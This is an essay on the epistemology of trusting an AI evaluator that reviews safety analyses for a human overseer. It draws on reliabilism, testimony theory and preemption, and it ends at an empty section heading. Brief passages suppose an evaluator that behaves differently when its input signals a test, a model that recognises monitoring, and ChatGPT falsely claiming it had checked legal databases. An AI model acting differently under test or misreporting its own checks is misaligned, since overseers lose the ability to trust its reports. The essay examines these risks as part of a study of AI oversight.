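Suppose an evaluator is right about 98% of short proofs and 70% of long safety arguments, and it has just approved a long safety argument. If its last 1,000 tasks were 900 short proofs and 100 long safety arguments, it was right about 95% of the time. If the tasks had been split evenly, it would have been right 84% of the time.

The 70% figure for long safety arguments may not be the right one for the overseer to use, because those arguments can be divided further. The evaluator might be right about 85% of those that concern monitoring and only half of those longer than 150 pages, and the document in front of her belongs to both groups. If the group is narrowed until it contains only this verdict on this document, the evaluator's reliability is either 100% or zero.

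Epistemologists call this the *generality problem*. Every verdict belongs to many kinds, some more reliable than others, and process reliabilism has no rule for choosing which kind determines whether a belief is justified. Hume faces a milder version because he held that the force of testimony depends on experience of the "particular kind of report". But he could treat the choice of kind as part of weighing the evidence, and a sensible person may be unsure about that. For a process reliabilist, the choice settles whether the overseer's belief is justified.

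A source's reliability also depends on where someone uses it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a thermometer that works perfectly except when a passing plane makes it display a random temperature. With no plane nearby, it would show the right temperature whatever that was, but it still isn't reliable if its owner uses it in an area with many planes.

Durán makes a similar point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, although critics thought some of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgments. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

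None of this yields a general rule for choosing the kind, but a rough one is enough for the overseer. It is to use the narrowest kind that she can identify in advance, that plausibly affects how often the evaluator errs, and that has enough cases in the record. This rules out the 95% figure, which mostly reflects proofs. It also limits how finely she can divide the record. If only six of the earlier safety arguments ran past 150 pages, she can learn very little from a score of three out of six.

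### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys had favoured judging algorithms by how often they are right, but in a 2020 lecture he argued that it also matters how serious their mistakes are. An error can be too rare to change the success rate and still be so bad that it should "undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about".

The Ariane 5 rocket is an example of what he had in mind. It broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight because its guidance software converted a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the software module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. One failure hardly changed the module's success rate, but nobody would still have called it reliable for Ariane 5. The equivalent for the overseer would be discovering that her evaluator had once passed an analysis whose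 second page stated that the monitoring was switched off at night.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) accepts that such errors are a real challenge but denies that a single one always destroys reliability. Durán says people should first find out what sort of error it was. If it was a random glitch in an otherwise reliable system, they have had *epistemic bad luck* and can keep their opinion of the algorithm. They can test for this by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same egregious error comes back, it is very unlikely to be luck and the fault is probably systematic.

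For systematic errors his answer depends on what went wrong with the indicators.

- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition system that works on bare faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should then suspend their reliance on it for masked faces, without giving it up for the rest.
- An indicator may be the wrong one. Durán's *anti-defeat clause* lets people rely on an indicator unless a better one is available that would make them give up the belief. Someone who relied on Wu and Zhang's accuracy figure would have to give way to an indicator that drew on actual theories of crime.
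- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had thought to test for this. Durán's remedy is scrutiny by the relevant community, which can override the other indicators, though he would reserve it for critical cases, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the algorithm.

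The test for bad luck works poorly for AI evaluators. Many language models can give different answers when run twice on the same document. If an evaluator misses a glaring flaw in one run out of five, a rerun will probably catch the flaw and make the miss look like bad luck. But the overseer usually sees only one run, and a one-in-five chance of missing something so obvious is a serious weakness. She would have to rerun the evaluator many times to learn how often it fails, and reruns on one document would not reveal a weakness that affects only other documents.

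The rest of Durán's answer is stronger, partly because it concedes a good deal to Humphreys. An egregious error adds to the count of failures, but it is also evidence about how the system works. Until someone explains it, it can be a defeater for verdicts on similar cases, though Durán is right that it need not be one for every case, as the example of the masks shows. The overseer should therefore find out which flaws the evaluator missed, as well as how many. If the twelve flawed analyses that it passed all failed in subtle ways, the 93% figure may be a fair guide. If three of them contained flaws that any attentive reader would have noticed, she has reason to trust the evaluator less than that figure suggests.

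### What the track record gives her

In the track-record variant, the overseer is well placed to meet the reliability view's two conditions. First, the evaluator must actually be reliable for analyses like this one, in the setting where she is using it. Second, she must have reason to believe that it is reliable, though only Hume's form of the view requires this. The record gives her that reason if she can trust the people who compiled it and if enough of the 200 analyses resembled the new one. A process reliabilist does not need her to have read the record, but will still want her to have no defeaters.

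Whether she then *knows* that the analysis is sound depends on how reliable the evaluator has to be, and neither Hume nor Durán gives a figure. "Most of the time" is too weak a standard, since a source that was right 70% of the time would meet it, and few people would say that anyone could gain knowledge from such a source alone. At 93%, she is well justified in believing the verdict, but it is doubtful that she knows it is right, since she cannot tell this pass from the ones that were wrong.

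A defender of the view can answer that this objection applies to only one evaluator. If only one pass in 10,000 were wrong, it would be strange to deny the overseer knowledge while granting it to someone who reads a thermometer. That is a fair answer, but a record of 200 cases is too short to establish such a low error rate. Even for analyses that specialists can check, they would have to examine about 30,000 representative passes and find none that were wrong before the overseer could be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

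## The view that knowledge comes from trusting a speaker, and whether an AI can be one

The reliability view requires a long record of past verdicts, which people who believe one another hardly ever have. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane, Washington, and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. Most hearers would believe her, and anti-reductionists think they are entitled to, unless they have a defeater. If that is right, and if an AI evaluator counts as a speaker, the overseer may be able to accept even a bare verdict.

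### A right to believe what one is told

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children, but it is strongest in them. C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's demand for experience more directly in *Testimony* (1992). He argued that hardly anyone has personally checked more than a few reports, so most of the experience people cite to show that reports are usually true consists of other reports. Coady also doubted that there could be a community whose reports never matched the facts, because nobody could work out what its members' words meant.

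This last argument is hard to extend to an AI evaluator. The overseer understands "no serious flaw" because she knows how people use those words, so she would understand the phrase just as well if the evaluator's verdicts bore no relation to flaws.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave anti-reductionism a more ambitious defence in 1993. His *Acceptance Principle* is that a person may accept an intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this right an *entitlement*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that a hearer can have an entitlement without being able to defend or even understand it, because an entitlement does not consist in having reasons. Burge supports the principle in three steps.

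1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can express thoughts.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings mostly form true beliefs and correct their mistakes.
3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

The source in this argument need not be human. Graham writes that it could be "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob", so an AI evaluator would qualify if it were a rational source in Burge's sense.

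An obvious objection is that rational beings sometimes have good reasons to lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever anyone's interests are. On his view, a shrewd liar isn't fully rational, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is, unless she has a special reason for suspicion. Graham objects that a thing can have a function without fulfilling it most of the time. A rabbit's danger detector may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep rabbits alive, and very few sperm fertilise an egg. So even if reason has the function of presenting the truth, rational speakers might not do so reliably.

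Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument and doubts only that it follows from the nature of reason. If the principle instead holds because of contingent facts about human social life, it may not hold for an AI that has never been part of that life.

Graham's reconstruction of Burge raises a further problem for the overseer. The entitlement requires that believing what one hears be reliable in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which people evolved language and learned their own languages. The speakers in those conditions were human. A hearer outside those conditions keeps her entitlement if she has no reason to think she is outside them. So someone who mistakes the evaluator's report for a colleague's email might be entitled to believe it, but an overseer who knows that a machine wrote it may not be. Ignorance was also an advantage under process reliabilism.

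The claim is also technical. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects that Burge's account can't adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. The overseer needs that distinction because an evaluator that can't assess safety analyses could still write an intelligible review of one.

### Giving one's word

Burge treats speech as a sign of truth. Defenders of the *assurance view* think this leaves out what is special about telling someone something. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. When a speaker tells someone that something is true, she freely takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran argues that this makes her words a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. In an example from a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of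 Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, Sang-Hee tells a friend that a store closes early tonight, and he changes his plans. On Moran's view, the friend has her assurance as well as evidence about closing times.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) holds that a speaker tells a hearer something when the hearer recognises that she intends him to gain a right to believe it by recognising that intention. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he thinks her word gives him no reason to believe this, he slights her. He would not slight her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he distrusted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. If he accepts her word and someone challenges him, he can hold her responsible for giving a reason. If she can't give one, she has misled him.

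An invitation to trust does not obviously make it more likely that it is noon, since liars issue the same invitation. Hinchman claims only that telling gives the listener a right to believe the speaker, which other information can defeat. Moran adds that the speaker's assurance is a good reason to believe only if the speaker is knowledgeable and trustworthy. But then a passer-by who overhears the woman, and knows that she is both, seems able to learn the time just as well as the man she addressed. The assurance view gives a good account of who may complain if she is wrong, but a less convincing account of who may believe her.

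### What an AI evaluator would need

On the assurance view, a speaker must have a belief to report, intend the hearer to rely on her, be sincere and be answerable for what she says.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that chatbots lack beliefs in the usual sense. It follows that they can't know anything, since knowledge requires belief. They can't be sincere either, because sincerity requires one's words to match one's beliefs. Magnus does not try to settle what belief is, but he places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks chatbots have the relevant kind of knowledge and sincerity.

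Magnus discusses some evidence against his view. Kenneth Li and collaborators trained a GPT model on records of games of Othello, a board game, and found signs that it represented the state of the board when it recommended a move. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text would mix those games with the history of Othello and with Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board would be part of a model of discourse. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show that such a system represents only words. The case against AI belief seems weaker than Magnus suggests.

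Intention may matter less than the assurance view implies. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that AI systems have no intentions but points out that readers learn things from private diaries, which their writers may never have meant anyone to read. He also cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's definition, under which an act of communication can be testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or if someone reasonably takes it to do so. An AI evaluator's verdict might meet the second condition, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons.

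Answerability is the hardest condition to meet. An evaluator is answerable in one sense, because the overseer can ask why it passed the analysis and get reasons. But Hinchman's speaker is also open to criticism if her reasons turn out to be worthless, and it is hard to see what criticism would mean to an evaluator. Freiman quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Many people contribute to an AI system, so those responsible may be hard to identify.

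The developer could instead assure the overseer that the evaluator performs well on analyses of this kind, which would be ordinary human testimony about the evaluator. But nobody at the developer has read this particular analysis, so nobody there can vouch for its soundness. On the assurance view, then, the overseer has no one's word that the analysis is sound.

### Knowledge from speakers who lack it

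Two cases in Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) suggest that people might be able to learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. In the first, Stella, a schoolteacher, rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it.

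In the second, a brain injury has left Bertha with two faults that cancel out. She consistently mistakes one kind of wild animal for another and lies about what she thinks she has seen. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it was a deer. Lackey argues that a neighbour who believes Bertha can come to know there was a deer, because her statements are reliable even though her beliefs are not.

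The neighbour's knowledge may seem doubtful because Bertha is lying to him. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) retells a case of Graham's in which nobody lies. An alien called Alan unknowingly wears lenses that invert colours, and his colour words are inverted too. The sky looks yellow to him, and he calls it "blue". People could apparently learn the colour of the sky from him.

A defender of the assurance view can accept Stella's case, because she takes responsibility for what she teaches even though she doesn't believe it. Her case is also of limited help to the overseer. Stella passes on something that biologists know, and an evaluator could do the same when it repeats an established result. But if nobody has yet established whether the new safety analysis is sound, the evaluator has no existing knowledge to pass on.

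Bertha and Alan are closer to the evaluator, because their words fit the facts even though no one before them in the chain has the right belief. If Lackey is right about such cases, a verdict could give the overseer knowledge without a speaker who believes it. That knowledge would then have to rest on reliability alone, rather than on the speaker's belief and sincerity. Lackey also thinks a hearer needs positive reasons of her own for accepting testimony. So her cases allow an AI to be a source of knowledge, but they don't entitle the overseer to trust a verdict on its own.

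### Instrument, testimony or something else

Because the evaluator lacks much of what a speaker is supposed to have, one option is to treat its verdict as an instrument reading. Iizuka, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some basis for assuming so, such as past success or other people's recommendations. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, notes that people check whether a thermometer is calibrated, never whether it is honest.

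Freiman objects that accounts of instruments deal with signs and indicators, whereas a conversational AI produces sentences. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because a thermometer that displayed "it is 21 degrees" would still be a thermometer. Freiman also reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" but allows that a passenger who discovers that no one is speaking can still rely on them.

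Others classify AI output as testimony proper. Iizuka describes Billy Wheeler's proposal that something is a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information as the situation requires, which Wheeler thinks some machines can do. Iizuka doubted that the widely available chatbots of the time could. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony and uses what the paper calls a "deceptive argument" to reject any intermediate category. An evaluator that passed Wheeler's test would be able to deceive, so its overseer would have to worry about its honesty as well as its calibration.

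Petruzella starts instead from how people treat chatbots. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, as they would with a human informant. He thinks people therefore owe AI output the same fair assessment they owe testimony, including when the output is about the AI's own inner states, his main subject. But people could be wrong to treat chatbots this way, and Petruzella says his claim is about how they treat AI output, not what it is. He also doesn't ask anyone to believe the output without evaluating it.

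Freiman proposes a separate category, which he calls *AI-testimony*. To qualify, an output must state a proposition or allow someone to infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must also feel similar to receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator's recorded instructions and a phone's reading of a brother's text message don't qualify, but the evaluator's written report probably does.

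The category describes the evaluator well enough, but the overseer can't use it to decide whether to believe the evaluator. Under Freiman's definition, a person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. The definition doesn't require reliability, so taken literally, it would let a chatbot that guessed at random give knowledge whenever it guessed right. His third condition also makes the label depend on presentation, so the same verdict might count as AI-testimony if it arrived as a chatty message but not if it arrived as a green light.

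Iizuka bases the distinction on the hearer rather than the source. An overseer who takes "no serious flaw" at face value regards the evaluator as a testifier, while one who uses the words to reach some other conclusion regards it as an instrument. For example, someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes that it is 1:45. She needs the clock to be stable, meaning that its reading varies regularly with the time, but she doesn't need it to be right.

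This suits the overseer rather well. If she knows that her evaluator often misses flaws of omission but seldom misses other flaws, she can read "no serious flaw" as "no serious flaw in what the document covers" and spend her week looking for omissions. Iizuka adds that many people can test the same AI repeatedly and share what they learn about its quirks, whereas doing this with a human witness would be impractical and somewhat rude.

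The most recent proposal, in the Virginia Tech thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), is to model AIs as human testifiers to answer particular questions, without claiming that they are testifiers. Words such as "intention" then apply only to the model, not to the AI itself. The thesis criticises philosophers who instead revise the concept of testimony to fit AI or invent new categories for it. It treats Ross's comparison between opaque AI and opaque experts as an example of the modelling method.

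The thesis draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on scientific analogies. Hesse sorted the features of a model into those known to match its target, those known to differ, and those whose match is still open. An AI evaluator resembles a human reviewer in that it reads documents and gives reasons, and it differs in that it can't lose its job. Whether its word deserves the same initial trust is still open. The analogy raises that question, but people have to answer it by finding out how often evaluators are right.

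### Noticing when something is wrong

A default right to trust is safer if the hearer can tell when she shouldn't use it. Iizuka shows how much this ability could help. Let *a* be the probability that a claim from the AI is true, and *b* the probability that the hearer sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the probability that a claim she believes is true is

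*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the hearer correctly sorts its true claims from its false ones 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims she believes are true. Iizuka stresses that nobody yet knows whether people can filter AI output this well.

The overseer's evaluator is right in about 93% of its passes. If she can't tell good passes from bad ones and sorts them correctly half the time, the figure stays at 93% under the formula. Sorting correctly 60% of the time would raise it to about 95%. But if fluent writing misled her, so that she sorted correctly only 40% of the time, it would fall to about 90%.

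Magnus goes through five methods that people use to decide whether to believe a source, and gives reasons to fear that these methods will work badly.

- They consider its *authority*. Magnus denies that a chatbot can have any, because it produces text without concern for truth. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing non-existent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing.
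- They consider its *style*. People who can write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can learn to imitate the style without the knowledge.
- They consider whether the *content* is plausible. This can still expose absurdities. Asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", ChatGPT said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But plausible content gives less support than it would from a person, because a chatbot doesn't separate assertions from guesses.
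- They test it on things they already know, which Magnus calls *calibration*. With a human expert, it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where theirs did. ChatGPT could answer well on a widely discussed topic and then badly on an obscure one next to it.
- They compare several sources, or *sample*. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once.

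Magnus allows that people might combine these methods or find others, and he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot. Some of his examples are also dated. ChatGPT couldn't open a legal database in 2023, but an evaluator that can search records and run code has a way to check some of its claims against something other than text.

His point about style still applies to such an evaluator, and it matters most in the reasons variant, where the overseer could easily mistake good prose for a good argument. His point about calibration is harder to apply, because he has in mind a user who asks a few questions in a chat and then changes the subject. Comparing 200 verdicts on one kind of document with specialists' answers is a much stronger test. But he also notes that developers keep changing their systems and that small differences in wording can change the output. The overseer's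 record therefore supports today's verdict only if the same version of the evaluator produced both, with much the same instructions.

### What the label decides

In the bare-verdict variant, whether the overseer needs evidence before believing the verdict can depend on whether it counts as an instrument reading or as testimony. If it is an instrument reading, she has no default right to believe it. She is like someone who finds an unfamiliar dial marked "soundness" with its needle pointing to "good", and she needs evidence that the dial is calibrated before she can learn anything from it. If the verdict is testimony and the anti-reductionists are right, she may trust it by default and needs evidence only if something gives her cause for doubt.

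Calling an AI a testifier does not by itself give the hearer that right. Even when Iizuka's hearer treats an AI as a testifier, her justification depends on how reliable the AI is and how well she filters its output. Hinchman's grounds for trusting first require a speaker who can be held to her word, and Burge's require a rational source that presents the truth unless something interferes. Philosophers have not yet shown that an AI evaluator is either, and a reductionist would not grant the right even to a human stranger. The overseer should therefore treat a bare verdict more like the reading on the dial.

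In the track-record variant, the label matters much less, because the record provides both evidence of calibration and a reductionist's reason for belief. The comparison with instruments can still mislead her, because an AI evaluator, unlike a thermometer, might behave differently if something in its input indicated a test. If she has evidence that hers does, a good record is not enough, and she also has to ask whether the evaluator is honest.

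## The view that a better judge's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Suppose an overseer spends a week reading a safety analysis and comes to suspect a serious flaw, but the evaluator, whose track record is better than hers, then reports that there is none. On the preemption view, she should believe the verdict and set her own reasons aside rather than weigh them against it, because mixing a weaker judgment into a better one makes the result worse.

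### From obeying to believing

The view began in political philosophy, where Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directives replace people's own reasons for acting. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but she sets both reasons aside when deciding to stop. Someone who believes an authority likewise keeps her own reasons but stops using them to decide what is true.

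Zagzebski thinks a person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working the matter out herself. The person may also do so if she conscientiously judges that a belief taken from him is more likely to survive her own conscientious reflection than one she forms herself.

Raz's argument for preemption concerns accuracy. Someone might make up her own mind first and then give some extra weight to the authority's answer. When the extra weight leads her to adopt the authority's answer, she does as well as the authority. In the other cases, she keeps her own answer and makes as many mistakes as before. Raz concluded that she can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

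Suppose the evaluator is right about 95% of analyses and the overseer about 70%, whether the analyses are sound or unsound, and that half of them are sound. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the overseer is no more likely to be wrong when the evaluator is. Out of 1,000 analyses, the results would be:

| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 665 | 35 |
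| Overseer wrong | 285 | 15 |

If she always follows the evaluator, she is right 950 times. Suppose she instead keeps her own answer in a fifth of the 320 disagreements, picked in a way unrelated to who is right. In those 64 cases she would be right 7 times and the evaluator 57 times, so her total would fall to 900.

Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a red or a green light would flash. When the light was green 75% of the time, people predicted green about 75% of the time, which would make them right in about 62.5% of cases. Rats chose green every time and were right in 75% of cases.

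### Preemption as a defeater

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defended a different version of this view in 2018, which Hexsel reconstructs and partly defends in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Their version is about how confident a person should be, and it treats an authority's judgment as a defeater for the layperson's own reasons. The argument applies to the overseer as follows.

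1. She knows how confident the evaluator is that the analysis is sound, and she has reason to think it better than she is at both finding the relevant evidence and assessing it.
2. If she also gives weight to a reason of her own that the evaluator has considered, however little, she will end up more or less confident than the evaluator.
3. She then has reason to think that her level of confidence is less accurate than the evaluator's.
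4. It would be irrational to prefer the less accurate one, so she should give her own reason no weight.

For instance, she may worry that the new model could recognise when the company is monitoring it. If the evaluator has considered this and still passed the analysis, she would count the worry twice by lowering her confidence because of it. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares such a reason to the red appearance of widgets that a colleague has said are under a red light. The widgets still look red, but this is no longer evidence of their colour.

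Grundmann limits preemption to reasons that belong to the authority's own field, and only under three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think

- that she has evidence in the field which the authority lacks,
- that the authority's judgment rests on matters outside its field, or
- that the same evidence would allow several equally rational conclusions.

This version is more careful than Zagzebski's, but its first step is hard to apply to an AI evaluator. A verdict of "no serious flaw" doesn't indicate how confident the evaluator is. The overseer can use the evaluator's track record instead, but that gives only its average accuracy over many verdicts. She may have reason to think this verdict is more or less likely than average to be right, and her own disagreement could be such a reason.

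### The total evidence view

Opponents of preemption think that an authority's word is strong evidence, which people should weigh with everything else they know. Lackey calls an expert whose word is used this way an adviser. Courts treat expert witnesses as advisers, since jurors hear experts from both sides and decide for themselves. An adviser should also be able to explain her judgment and answer questions about it. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who gave her no details. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as his doctor, because she couldn't answer his questions. An overseer who reports only a verdict to the board would be in much the same position.

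Lackey also objects to the argument from accuracy. She argues that even if people should always follow the authority, they needn't discard their own reasons, because they could treat the authority's word as always outweighing those reasons. Hexsel replies that this works for what to believe but not for how confident to be, because a reason with any weight should make at least a small difference to confidence.

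Her other objection is that a person could do better than always following the authority by making an exception when she is certain that it is wrong. That depends on how often she is right when she is certain. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 analyses contain the sort of contradiction that the overseer is good at spotting, and that she is right about 98 of these while the evaluator is right about 95. If she trusted herself on those and the evaluator on the rest, she would be right 953 times, compared with 950 if she always followed the evaluator. Raz excludes this possibility by assuming that she has no other relevant information. But Hexsel, following Grundmann, points out that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. The overseer therefore needs evidence that she is right more than 95% of the time when she feels certain,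 and few people have kept a record that would show this.

Lackey and Grundmann disagree most sharply about absurd testimony. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient is then still weighing the advice against her own beliefs, because it is absurd only in light of what she already believes about pills. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski can't appeal to preempted reasons, but he thinks the patient has others. The patient would have heard if doctors commonly prescribed so many pills, so she has evidence that other experts disagree. People can also use logic or knowledge from another field.

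Grundmann accepts that it could be rational for the patient to believe the doctor if she had no access to other medical opinion. He softens this by arguing that a sense of absurdity is a poor guide for laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that has no prize behind it and offers a switch. About 85% of people refuse, even though switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. This is a fair warning against trusting one's sense that an expert must be wrong, but it does little to make believing the doctor seem reasonable.

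Corrupt authorities are a more serious problem. Lackey argues that preemption would make it rational for someone raised in a white supremacist group to believe its leaders, because the group has shaped the beliefs she would use to judge them. In later work, which Hexsel discusses, she adds the case of a gynaecologist who assaulted patients and could tell them this was standard practice. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when the patient learns what the doctor really believes, and a liar doesn't believe what he says. This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful, because an overseer needs evidence that the evaluator reports the flaws it detects before she can let its verdict replace her own reasons.

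A further objection is that the believer loses her own basis for the belief. Christoph Jäger criticised Zagzebski's "Hobbesian approach" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), partly because of what it implies when a person and an authority already agree. Suppose the overseer has worked through the analysis and correctly found it sound, and the evaluator then passes it. On the preemption view, her belief that it is sound should now rest only on the evaluator's verdict. Katherine Dormandy has raised a similar objection. Grundmann answers that the verdict is still the safer basis, since the overseer may have reached the right answer by accident. But if the evaluator later proved faulty, she may have little to fall back on, because, as Lackey points out, someone who has relied wholly on an authority has had little reason to gather evidence or hear opposing views.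 She may also have lost some understanding, even if her belief is accurate.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks these objections are stronger when the authority is an AI. If a system is usually right, people may wrongly assume it has already considered whatever they know. AI systems can also shape what people read, which makes it harder to notice that something is wrong, and they don't show hesitation as a human expert might. Finally, a doctor who replaces her reasoning with an unexplained output gives up her own reasons and gets no others in return. This last point applies less to an evaluator that accurately explains its verdicts.

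Lange proposes a total evidence view in which people defer to a recognised AI authority by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations.

- *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, as when an evaluator tested on software monitoring reviews an argument about biological risks.
- *Reliability undermining.* Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
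- *Conflicting authority.* A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. The overseer might have learned yesterday that the company is about to switch off a monitor.

Lange thinks this rule gives people a reason to keep their skills, since someone has to notice when one of the conditions holds. He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, although medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close.

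In practice, Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Grundmann also lets people use evidence that the authority lacks, and he would take other experts' disagreement into account. If none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers, as Grundmann's layperson does. Neither rule gives the overseer a reason to hesitate merely because she read the same document and reached the opposite conclusion.

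### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Both sides in this dispute assume that there is an authority to follow or weigh. Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be such an authority. According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, he reasons that because people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't give testimony, philosophers should define epistemic authority in a way that can include AI systems. Lange similarly thinks that superior reliability may be enough for authority.

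Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems aren't experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. On their view, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. The paper also allows AI "weak authority in certain contexts", according to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. Mizrahi (2025) is stricter, arguing in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

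However, an AI may have authority without being an expert. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say that the usual comparison between AI and human experts is meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

How much this matters depends on the argument for preemption. Raz's argument requires only accuracy, so it would apply even to a thermometer, and the overseer could follow the evaluator every time without settling whether it understands anything. Constantin and Grundmann also assume that the authority has considered the layperson's evidence and weighed it well. An evaluator that relied on superficial features could be right 95% of the time without considering the overseer's worry about monitoring. Ferrario and colleagues' doubts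 about AI understanding are therefore a reason to question this second argument, even for a very accurate system.

### What her disagreement is worth

The 1,000 analyses in the earlier example show what the overseer would lose by ignoring her own opinion. She and the evaluator agree about 680 of them, and they are right about 665. The chance that the verdict is right when they agree is

0.95 × 0.70 / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 98%.

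They disagree about the other 320, and the evaluator is right about 285 of these. The chance that the verdict is right when they disagree is

0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%.

If she only has to answer "sound" or "unsound", she should always give the evaluator's answer, because even when they disagree, the evaluator is about eight times as likely to be right as she is. But if she needs to be 95% confident in a verdict before she accepts it, she should accept it when they agree and ask for further review when they disagree. She would then accept 680 verdicts, of which 15 would be wrong. An overseer who ignored her own opinion would have the same 95% confidence in every verdict and accept all 1,000, including 50 that were wrong. The more cautious overseer would, however, send 320 verdicts for review, of which 285 would have been right.

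Raz is therefore right about which answer the overseer should prefer, and the total evidence view is right about how confident she should be in it. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, go further and argue that Grundmann's principle is false, given some reasonable assumptions about reliability. Lange's rule also gives the wrong result here. The overseer isn't comparable to the evaluator in reliability and may have no new evidence, so under the rule she should defer, even though the verdict doesn't justify the confidence she needs.

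A preemptionist can accept most of this. Grundmann himself imagines an expert who is right about 90% of calculations and 1,000 laypeople who are right slightly more than half the time. He says that if the laypeople work independently and all get the same answer, their answer outweighs the expert's. On an either-or question with even prior odds, 55 laypeople would be enough, even if each were right only 51% of the time. But if 55 weak opinions can outweigh an expert, a single one must be worth something, and the overseer's is much better than 51%. She can treat her disagreement as a reading from a second, less accurate instrument, without counting the reasons behind her opinion a second time.

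The figures also depend on what share of the analyses are sound. If four in five were sound, as in the track-record variant, a pass she disagreed with would be right about 97% of the time, which is enough for her to accept it. A verdict of "seriously flawed" she disagreed with would be right only about 67% of the time.

### When they make the same mistakes

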